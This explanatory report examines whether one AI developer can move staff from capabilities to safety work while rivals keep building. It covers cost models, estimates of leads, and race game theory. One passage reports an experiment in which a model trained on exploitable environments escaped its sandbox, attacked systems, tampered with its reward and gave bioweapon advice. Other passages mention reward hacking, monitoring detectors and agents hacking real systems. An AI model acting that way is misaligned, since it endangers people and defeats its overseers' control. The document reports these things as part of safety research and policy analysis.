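# Whether one AI developer can shift staff to safety while its rivals keep building

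## What it means to move staff from capabilities to safety

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to help those models do more. Safety work is research and engineering meant to keep them from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend), monitoring, security and testing. Redeployment means moving existing staff, and often the computing power they use, from capabilities work to safety work.

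If a developer with several close rivals moves half of its capabilities researchers to safety work for six months, its next model will probably come later than planned. The move is unilateral, meaning that its rivals have not promised to do the same, and they may pull ahead during that time. People inside and outside the industry disagree about whether a developer can do this and stay competitive, and about what would have to change if it cannot.

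Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a recent real example. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei announced on November 30, 2026, that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to alignment and related projects. He also announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

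### How developers make a frontier model

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to make it better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. This gives the model broad knowledge. In reinforcement learning, developers set the model tasks and it learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Each task sits in an "environment", software that presents the problem, lets the model act (by running code, for instance) and scores the result. Sometimes the model finds a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

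*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed", the product of one simple optimization step repeated on a vast amount of computing power. Because nobody writes the model's behavior line by line, a developer has to find out by experiment how its model behaves.

Computing power, or compute, is time on the specialized chips in data centers. Training runs, small experiments, safety tests, monitoring and answering customers all compete for it. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier to preserve capacity for existing ones. Researchers also use compute to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks for them, such as coding and running experiments. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating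 its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of compute a day on agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

The main American AI developers in December 2026 are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic, and Google DeepMind (maker of Gemini). Most lists also include Meta. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

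### What the redeployed researchers would do

Some of them would work on alignment training, where their old skills carry over almost directly. Pachocki describes two methods in current use. The first rewards the model during reinforcement learning for following a written set of principles, with another AI system usually acting as the judge. The model may still behave badly in situations unlike those it met in training. The second uses pretraining data chosen to make the model inclined to behave well from the start, but further training on very hard goals can weaken that inclination. Both methods are part of the same training process that makes the model more capable, so the people who run that process are well suited to change it.

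Repairing reinforcement learning environments requires the people who build them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the best evidence that these repairs count as safety work. The company trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox (the sealed computing environment meant to contain it) and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building bioweapons when a grader would reward it for doing so. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations. Because the company picked the environments for their faults, the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in ordinary training. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in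 April 2026, it flagged problems in more than 10% of those in its production mix and asked the staff who had built them to do the testing and fixing.

Monitoring is closer to building a new product. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. People have to design the detectors and judge the alerts, and the alerts are hard to judge without knowing what a normal training run looks like.

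Security needs less of this knowledge. It includes cutting research computers off from the internet, reducing the number of accounts that can reach a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and isolating any code a model writes. Anthropic drew heavily on product engineers for this work. Testing falls somewhere in between. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual aim is a "safety case", a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Outsiders can write parts of such a case but would depend on the training staff for much of the evidence.

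The half of the capabilities staff that moves would not all be equally useful. A specialist in reinforcement learning could start working on faulty environments within days. Someone who has spent years making pretraining more efficient might need months to become a good safety researcher, and a six-month posting leaves little time for that.

The boundary between the two kinds of work is also less firm than the definitions suggest. Pachocki writes that concrete progress on alignment has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment technique in which people's judgments of a model's answers supply the reward. It was also key to making early AI assistants usable. In July, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had merged its safety and research organizations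 under one vice president. A company organized this way could move staff to safety without changing anyone's manager, but it could also claim to have moved them when very little had changed.

### Four acts that are easy to confuse

A developer can decide separately whether to move staff, move compute, pause training or delay release. Rivals can see some of these changes far more clearly than others.

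Staff moves are nearly invisible to outsiders. From April 2026 Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated some researchers out of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Strictly, only the researchers were redeployed from capabilities work, and Anthropic did not say how many there were. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. Most had done so by early summer, and Anthropic published its account on August 31. A rival might have heard about the move through gossip, but could not have relied on it. Even public claims can be hard to settle. After the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) explains in a correction that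 nobody disputed that senior staff within existing teams had taken on the separate risk areas.

Compute is even harder to observe from outside, and it may matter more than headcount. OpenAI said in September that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday. If that ratio is accurate and an agent's day equals a person's, a group of 100 capabilities researchers has 410 workdays of effort available each day. If 50 people move to safety work and all the agents stay behind, the group loses about 12% of its effort. If half the agents move too, it loses half. The 12% is surely too low, because people still set the priorities, and Kahn reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. But a developer that announces a large transfer of staff without mentioning compute has left out much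 of the information needed to judge the shift. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told TIME that the company had redirected a significant amount of both staff and compute, which is too vague for a rival to act on. OpenAI gives a firmer figure for monitoring, which uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute (compute for running models, as opposed to training them) being monitored.

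A pause is a temporary stop to some or all training or testing. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026 and disclosed it afterwards. A pause does not by itself move staff to safety work, since they can design the next model or run smaller experiments instead. Other work can also continue during a pause. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that most of OpenAI's research, product work and deployment carried on. The developers prefer the word "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of capability without stopping it.

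Outsiders can see a delayed release most easily, because customers are waiting for the product. In August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing the release of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But a delay may do little to slow capability, because the developer can still use the finished model in its own research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, treats release and development separately. At the "High" capability level, OpenAI withholds a model from deployment until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release.

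News coverage often conflates these acts. Rojas described Anthropic's November decision as a delay to pretraining that did not affect current models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco 2026, CNN) described the same essay as announcing a pause in general release. A rival deciding how to respond would want to know which was being delayed, because a delay to pretraining holds back the next generation of models, while a delay to release can let research continue at full speed.

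### Where race pressure comes from

Race pressure is the incentive to keep moving fast because rivals are, even when a developer's own staff would rather slow down. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has warned that such "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

The most obvious risk of moving staff to safety is lost revenue. Customers can switch to whichever model is best, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes both leading companies as trying to look careful without slowing so much that customers leave. Redeployment can also reduce sales directly by interrupting product work. While Anthropic's engineers worked on security, its product teams stopped developing most new features.

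*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose in November on the news that it was holding back its next model, even though investors pay for expected growth and would be expected to punish delay. This is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to losing half the capabilities researchers for half a year, because it is a single market reaction to a delay of about six weeks that left existing products untouched.

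Competition for researchers can make a shift to safety harder or easier. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes companies hiring from the same small pool of researchers, and a capabilities researcher who dislikes being reassigned can find similar work at a competitor. But some researchers leave because they think their employer is moving too fast. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without its pause.

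The last channel is fear of who would lead instead. A developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can conclude that falling behind would make the world less safe, which turns a commercial motive into a moral one. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that even if one lab wants to act responsibly, "others can still cut corners to catch up, maybe disastrously", and so everyone speeds up. Governments reason similarly about China. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. This argument is the hardest for an American company to answer, because Chinese developers would be free to continue even if all its domestic rivals reached an agreement.

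### Three positions

One view is that a developer can make this shift alone. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where management puts safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field. It describes its own 2026 measures as pacing within a company. Pachocki likewise says OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", though he adds that broader interventions are required. This view is most plausible for short or partial shifts, or for a developer with a comfortable lead (the time a rival would need to reach its present capability).

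Others hold that developers must act together, because one that slows down alone falls behind while its rivals keep going. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organization Apollo Research, says that slowing voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race". Adler wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. OpenAI has promised to work with other developers on common standards "with or without government support", and Altman has talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Anyone who takes this position has to explain how companies would check on each other, since little of a redeployment is visible from outside.

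The third position is that developers will not make the shift, alone or together, until a government forces it or a shared shock changes every developer's view of the danger at about the same time. The summer's pauses fit this account, since they followed incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems. Some calls for government help have come from inside the industry, including the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, in which more than 1,100 employees of four developers asked Washington to help build a way of slowing development if needed. Anthropic's November delay fits less well, because no law required it and Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted it, although it came only four months after the July break-ins.

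## What a shift of staff costs, and how much lead there is to spend

Moving staff to safety work delays a developer's progress. Both the delay and the developer's lead over its nearest rival can be measured in months. If the delay is shorter than the lead, the developer is still ahead when its staff return.

### A simple cost model

Economists often use a formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. For AI research it would be:

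speed = staff^a × compute^b

Staff and compute are fractions of what the developer normally devotes to capabilities work, so a speed of 1 is its normal pace. The powers a and b set how much each input matters. If a company divides its budget efficiently under this formula, each power equals that input's share of spending. The example below uses a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, which are illustrative but close to OpenAI's split in 2024, when it reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute (41% and 59%).

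If half the capabilities staff move to safety work for six months and all the compute stays on capabilities work, progress slows to 0.5^0.4, or about 0.76, of its normal speed. The developer makes about 4.5 months of progress in that time, a loss of about 1.5 months. The table shows other cases, calculated the same way, for a developer that starts two months ahead of a rival with the same normal pace.

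| What leaves capabilities work for six months | Speed | Progress lost | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the staff | 0.76 | 1.5 months | About half a month ahead |
| Half the compute | 0.66 | 2 months | About level |
| Half the staff and half the compute | 0.50 | 3 months | 1 month behind |
| Everything (a full stop) | 0 | 6 months | 4 months behind |

On these numbers, a two-month lead would last about eight months if half the staff moved to safety, four months if half the compute moved too, and two months in a full stop. The table leaves out delayed releases because they mainly reduce sales rather than slow research.

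The formula treats all researchers as alike, although losing the few people who understand a pretraining run would hurt far more than losing the same number at random. It leaves out the weeks people would need to get back up to speed on their old work. It also assumes that the rival's speed stays the same whatever the developer does.

### How far people and compute can replace each other

The answer also depends on how well a developer can make up for missing people with more compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The Cobb-Douglas formula fixes it at 1. People and compute replace each other easily when it is above 1, and are complements when it is below 1, so each is of limited use without the other.

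At an elasticity of zero, the scarcer input limits the speed of research. Half the staff could then run only half the experiments, so the speed would fall to 0.5 and the six-month shift would set the developer back 3 months instead of 1.5. Half the compute would also sit idle, so the developer could give it to the safety teams without slowing down further. At the opposite extreme, where compute replaces people perfectly, the setback would be 1.2 months. The 1.5-month figure is therefore much more likely to be far too low than far too high.

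There is little evidence on the elasticity's true value. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also assumes an elasticity of 1, and adds that if scientists were harder to replace, the best investment plan might include more spending on them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI, which said "there's no good estimate of this key parameter that we know about". Epoch added that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy.

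Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily compute can replace researchers. Over that decade compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest they could swap one for the other. This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. In the example, with the same 40% and 60% weights, that implies a loss of 1.3 months.

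In their second approach, they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the frontier model, so they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. That number is the company's research compute divided by the compute for training its models. Chips got cheaper, but frontier models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero means a loss of 3 months.

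Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that, for the second approach, this comes close to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Their headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. The first approach has better data, but adding training compute to the regression changed its estimate, which should not have happened if the approach were correctly specified.

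The estimates describe ten years in which companies could reorganize around cheap compute. A developer that loses half its researchers in one month doesn't have that time, which is another reason to lean towards the longer delays. At an elasticity of 0.5, the six-month shift delays the developer by 1.7 months. At 0.2, the delay is 2.3 months, which is longer than a two-month lead.

### When AI agents do much of the research

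Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed nothing to research labor before 2025, an assumption that would fail badly today. At OpenAI's reported ratio of agents to people, moving half the people and none of the agents removes only about 12% of the research effort. The speed in the formula then drops to 0.95, and the developer loses about nine days over six months. If half the agents move too, the loss is again 1.5 months, before counting the compute they run on.

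Nine days is surely too optimistic. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) offers a better model, which treats research as a range of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. The human-only share shrinks as AI improves, but while any of those tasks remain, the rest of the research has to wait for them. If choosing which experiments to run is one of them, and the people who choose are among those who move to safety, the agents may spend their time on the wrong experiments. In the worst case, where the human tasks set the pace for all the others, losing half the people halves the speed, and the delay is back to 3 months.

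Moving the same number of staff to safety could delay a developer by anywhere from days to months, depending on what those people had been working on. A developer could find out how long the delay would be by trying it with one team.

### If progress compounds

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If better models speed up research, a small delay now could grow into a large one.

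A temporary slowdown does not have to put a developer further and further behind, measured in months. If a developer's speed depends on how capable its own models already are, a slow period makes it follow the same accelerating path later. A developer that runs at 0.76 of full speed for six months ends up 1.5 months late on that path, and it stays 1.5 months late after it returns to full speed.

What grows is the amount of capability that 1.5 months represents. For illustration, take one month of progress at the starting pace as the unit, and let each unit add a twelfth to the original speed. At the end of the six months the developer is 2.3 units behind where it would have been. After six more months at full speed it is 3.7 units behind. Without compounding the figure would be 1.5 both times. A lead of two months therefore pays for the same amount of slowing as before, but overspending it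 has worse consequences. (All this assumes that the rival is on the same path. A rival with much more compute would be on a steeper one.)

Researchers disagree about how strongly AI progress compounds, which also depends on the elasticity of substitution between people and compute. Whitfill and Wu show that if the two are complements, a fixed stock of compute caps what extra AI researchers can add. Explosive growth would then require each improvement in algorithms to make the next one easier, which they consider fairly implausible. If people and compute are substitutes, such growth looks possible. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought is more confident that the feedback loop from automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns. It names limited compute and months-long training runs as the main obstacles, and expects workarounds for both.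 In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but say the consequences are less clear.

A developer can also slow the feedback loop directly, without moving any staff. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a rule Anthropic adopted in November that requires it to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one.

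### What safety work gives back

The developer recovers some of the lost progress, because a model trained on repaired environments learns to do the task instead of cheating on it, which also makes it a better product. If the people who move still contribute a fifth as much to capability as they did before, the six-month shift sets the developer back 1.1 months instead of 1.5. Other safety work contributes much less to capability. Monitoring, for example, uses compute that could have gone to research.

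Avoiding accidents may be worth more. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that by October, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A shift that prevented one three-week stoppage would recover nearly half of the 1.5 months, but it is hard to show that the redeployed staff would have prevented it. A developer whose training already runs smoothly has less to gain.

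Rivals can share in these benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt safety techniques that Anthropic has published. This is good for safety, and arguably the best result that redeployed staff could achieve, but it does nothing for the developer's lead. If a published technique also improves training, rivals gain the improvement without moving any researchers to safety, so it does little to offset the lead the developer gave up. Amodei does say that responsible practices attract recruits, a benefit that rivals cannot copy immediately, though he adds that other companies soon take an interest in whatever practice the recruits mention. He says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but he does not say how many months of lead this came to.

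### How large the lead is

A lead is hard to measure in months because developers release models at intervals and two models seldom have the same score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to estimate it. An analyst can match the trailing model to the frontier model that scores just above it, match it to the one that scores just below, or fit smooth lines through both groups and compare the lines. The first two methods err in opposite directions, and the author prefers the third.

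There is little sign that any American developer has a stable lead. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from dozens of benchmarks. Frontier models had been gaining about 15 points a year, so a score can be converted into months ahead of or behind the trend. By this measure, OpenAI went from 5.7 months behind in September 2024 to 1.6 months ahead in December, and Google DeepMind went from 7.2 months behind to 0.6 months ahead within May 2024. These swings are old, and a position against a trend is not quite the same as a lead over a particular rival, but they show that one release can wipe out more than the two months in the worked example.

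The gap between American and Chinese models has been steadier. Epoch AI calculates that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's AI testing center judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios suggested that the American lead might have collapsed.

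Much of the later evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many of the best are Chinese. Epoch AI found in the first months of 2026 that open-weight models lagged the closed frontier by four months on average. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' scores. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap in hacking ability is wider. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

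Some figures make the gap look smaller because they measure it in test scores rather than months. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the difference in scores between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. On a test where most good models already score near the maximum, several months of progress may raise the score very little.

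Three to seven months is a fair working range for the lead over China. It may underestimate the lead in research, since these comparisons cover released models and a developer may be using a better one internally. The same gap in capability is also a shorter lead in months when progress is faster, provided that the follower speeds up too. Epoch AI's four-month gap was 8 points on its index. At the older pace of 15 points a year, that would have been a lead of more than six months.

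### How a lead shrinks

Rivals do not have to repeat all of the leader's research. They can read its papers and learn from its released products that an approach works, even if they do not know the details. They can hire its staff, who know which experiments failed. They may also steal its code or weights.

The most disputed method is distillation, in which a follower sends large numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This is far cheaper than discovering the same abilities from scratch. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported in July that Anthropic says Chinese rivals are rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, and Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, regards distillation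 as a business problem that Amodei has presented as a security threat. Whatever the motive, a developer that shifts staff to safety can't rely much on a lead that rivals can copy. Parrack goes furthest, calling the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as other states can take it through distillation, stolen weights or copied algorithms.

Copying affects the four acts differently. If a developer moves staff but keeps releasing models on its usual schedule, rivals can distill as much as before. If it delays a release, they can distill less, because they can't query a model they can't access. Moving people to security work protects against theft whether or not the model is public, so that part of a redeployment may preserve some of the lead the developer would otherwise lose.

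Copying also ties a follower's speed to the leader's. *America First* suggests that if Chinese and open-weight developers depend heavily on American models, a coordinated slowdown in the United States would slow them too, though its author calls this speculation. In the example, if half of the follower's progress depended on the leader's, a leader running at 0.76 would slow the follower to 0.88, and the six-month shift would shorten the lead by 0.7 months instead of 1.5.

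### Amodei's limit on slowing down

In September Amodei gave the best-known statement of how much American companies can afford to slow down. Shultz quotes him as saying that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If the companies slow by more than that, Amodei argued, projects associated with the party will pull ahead. Those projects would run the alignment risks that the American companies were trying to avoid, and if they avoided an alignment failure, they could dominate democracies militarily.

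The arithmetic is right if the Chinese developers don't change their pace. With a three-month lead, American developers could all move half their capabilities staff to safety for six months and still be ahead. If they moved half their compute too, they would use up the whole lead. Stopping completely for six months would put them three months behind, though with a seven-month lead they would still be ahead. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to pretraining is not a complete stop, but even counted as one, it is less than half of Raschka's 93 days.

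Amodei hopes to gain more time than this limit allows. In the same essay, he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. One year is longer than any recent measure of the lead, and two years is longer than the largest gap Epoch AI has recorded. To get that much time, the United States would have to widen its lead or persuade China to slow down as well.

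Amodei proposed to do both. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that tighter chip controls and related measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The lead may be widening. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. But the same measures make an agreement harder to reach. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within days.

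Parrack raises a more basic objection, that Amodei is counting the wrong advantage. He argues that the American lead in research is only a few months, while the lead in compute is about nine to one and would take China years to close. Because American companies divide that compute among themselves, he compares single companies and estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion to compute, so he estimates that the American developer's research would be about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

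If that is correct, the limit hardly constrains an American developer. One that moved half its staff would still work 1.4 times as fast as its Chinese rival. If it also gave up half its compute, it would work at 0.95 times the rival's speed and lose about nine days in six months. However, developers with such an advantage should have been extending their lead all along, and on the measures above the gap has stayed much the same or narrowed. Copying could explain this, as could followers knowing which approaches have already worked. Either way, a plan for slowing down should not use the 1.9 directly. Parrack's figure is a better guide to how quickly the United States could regain a lead after securing its laboratories.

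Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what kind of lead is meant. A three-month lead on general benchmarks, a lead of six or seven months in hacking and a nine-to-one advantage in compute would each support a different limit. None of these figures measures the ability to build drones, which also takes factories, minerals and engineers. The criticism is fair, because Amodei fears military domination and has not explained how many months' lead in model capability would produce it.

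*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would slow American developers by perhaps 1 to 2%, or two to four days over six months, while they have a tenfold advantage in compute. Moving half the capabilities staff would cause a much larger loss, 24% in the simple model, so reassurance about ordinary safety rules doesn't apply to it. By November Amodei seemed more relaxed about trading speed for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads him as saying that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

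A developer has to decide when to use its lead as well as how much of it to use. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan in which the leading companies, if they take alignment seriously, pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts. They would pause at the last possible moment, because alignment research is most useful on the most advanced models. Six months of redeployment now would use up time that this plan saves for later. The argument for acting earlier is that a developer may lose its lead before using it, as the swings among American companies suggest.

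Amodei's limit applies to American developers slowing down together. A developer that slows down alone probably has another American company as its nearest rival, and its lead over that company may be two months or nothing. Anthropic could stay well ahead of Moonshot throughout a six-month shift and still fall behind OpenAI in the first few weeks.

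## Race models in which developers choose between speed and safety

A developer that moves staff to safety work makes less progress, while its rivals benefit from the lower risk of disaster as much as it does. Whether the shift is worth making depends partly on what those rivals do. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, is one way to work this out.

### A game with two developers

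Suppose two equally matched developers each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to shift staff to safety work or keep building. They compete for a prize worth 100, which represents the profits and influence of leading the industry. If they make the same choice, they split the prize equally. If only one shifts, the builder gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of disaster is 10% if both shift, 25% if one does and 30% if neither does. In a disaster, the prize is destroyed and each developer loses a further amount, D. The numbers are illustrative.

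Each developer's expected payoff is its share of the prize times the chance of avoiding disaster, minus D times the chance of disaster. For example, a developer that builds while its rival shifts can expect 0.75 × 80 − 0.25D, or 60 − 0.25D.

| | Rival shifts | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer shifts | 45 − 0.1D | 15 − 0.25D |
| Developer builds | 60 − 0.25D | 35 − 0.3D |

If the rival shifts, the developer does better by shifting too when 45 − 0.1D is more than 60 − 0.25D, which is true when D is above 100. If the rival builds, the developer does better by shifting only when 15 − 0.25D is more than 35 − 0.3D, which is true when D is above 400. Both developers always prefer shifting together to building together.

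When D is below 100, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building, whether or not the other shifts, but both would gain if both shifted. At D = 50, each gets 20 if both build and 40 if both shift, but a developer that shifts alone falls from 20 to 2.5. Even a rival's sincere promise to shift doesn't make shifting worthwhile, because the developer would get 47.5 by building and 40 by shifting too.

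When D is between 100 and 400, the game becomes an assurance game (also known as a stag hunt), in which each developer prefers to shift if it expects the other to shift, and to keep building otherwise. At D = 200, each gets 25 if both shift and −25 if both build, while a developer that shifts alone gets −35. Both shifting and both building can last, since neither developer gains by changing its choice on its own. At D = 200, a developer should shift if it thinks the chance of its rival shifting is above 40%. This threshold is about 63% at D = 150 and 14% at D = 300.

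When D is above 400, a developer does better by shifting staff to safety even if its rival keeps building. At D = 500, for example, it loses 110 by shifting and 115 by building.

These ranges depend heavily on how much risk each shift removes. Here the first developer to shift removes 5 percentage points and the second removes 15, which makes sense if one careless developer is enough to cause most disasters. If the first shift instead produced most of the reduction, cutting the risk to 15%, then for any D between 120 and 460 each developer would want to shift only if the other did not, and each would try to leave the shift to its rival.

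### The danger each developer believes in

Nobody knows the true value of D or the probabilities, so each developer acts on its own beliefs about them. It also counts its own losses, which may be far smaller than the public's. If a company would lose 150 in a disaster and everyone else would lose many thousands, it will choose as if D were 150 unless its leaders care about the public's losses too.

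Developers with different beliefs can end up in odd positions. If one believes D is 500 and the other believes it is 200, the first shifts regardless and the second, knowing this, follows. If the second believes D is 50, it keeps building and takes most of the prize. Two developers that both believe D is 200 can still end up racing if each suspects the other of believing it is 50. (This is why a shock that visibly raises everyone's D could change behavior so much.)

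Developers' public statements do little to show whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked if he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Hassabis answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that he would prefer it. These answers fit both games, because in both, everyone prefers stopping together to racing together. A better test would be to ask whether they would still pause if they could keep building while everyone else had stopped.

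*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that most leaders already think the danger is high enough to put them in an assurance game. In its model, each side either builds superintelligence or does not, and the race becomes an assurance game when the chance of disaster passes W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have both given figures at least that high. The ratio of nine is the weak point, because, as one commenter objected, a leader who expects superintelligence to save him from aging and death might put a very high value on winning.

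### More rivals, more hostility, more information

The formal literature on AI races largely grew out of *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each of n teams is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between the teams.

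If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the added danger matters only if that team wins, which is less likely with more rivals. Lower enmity (e) leads teams to choose more safety. If e falls to 0.5, two teams both choose complete safety.

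Information generally raises the risk in this model. For two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is zero if neither knows any team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. But when enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Extra teams can also lower the risk if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own.

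The result about information depends on the assumption that the slightest lead decides the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck, so the weaker of two states sometimes wins. In its model, races in which a small lead is decisive are usually more dangerous. In other races, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. AI developers constantly publish test scores, so this model is probably the better guide, though none of these results covers knowing whether a rival has kept a promise.

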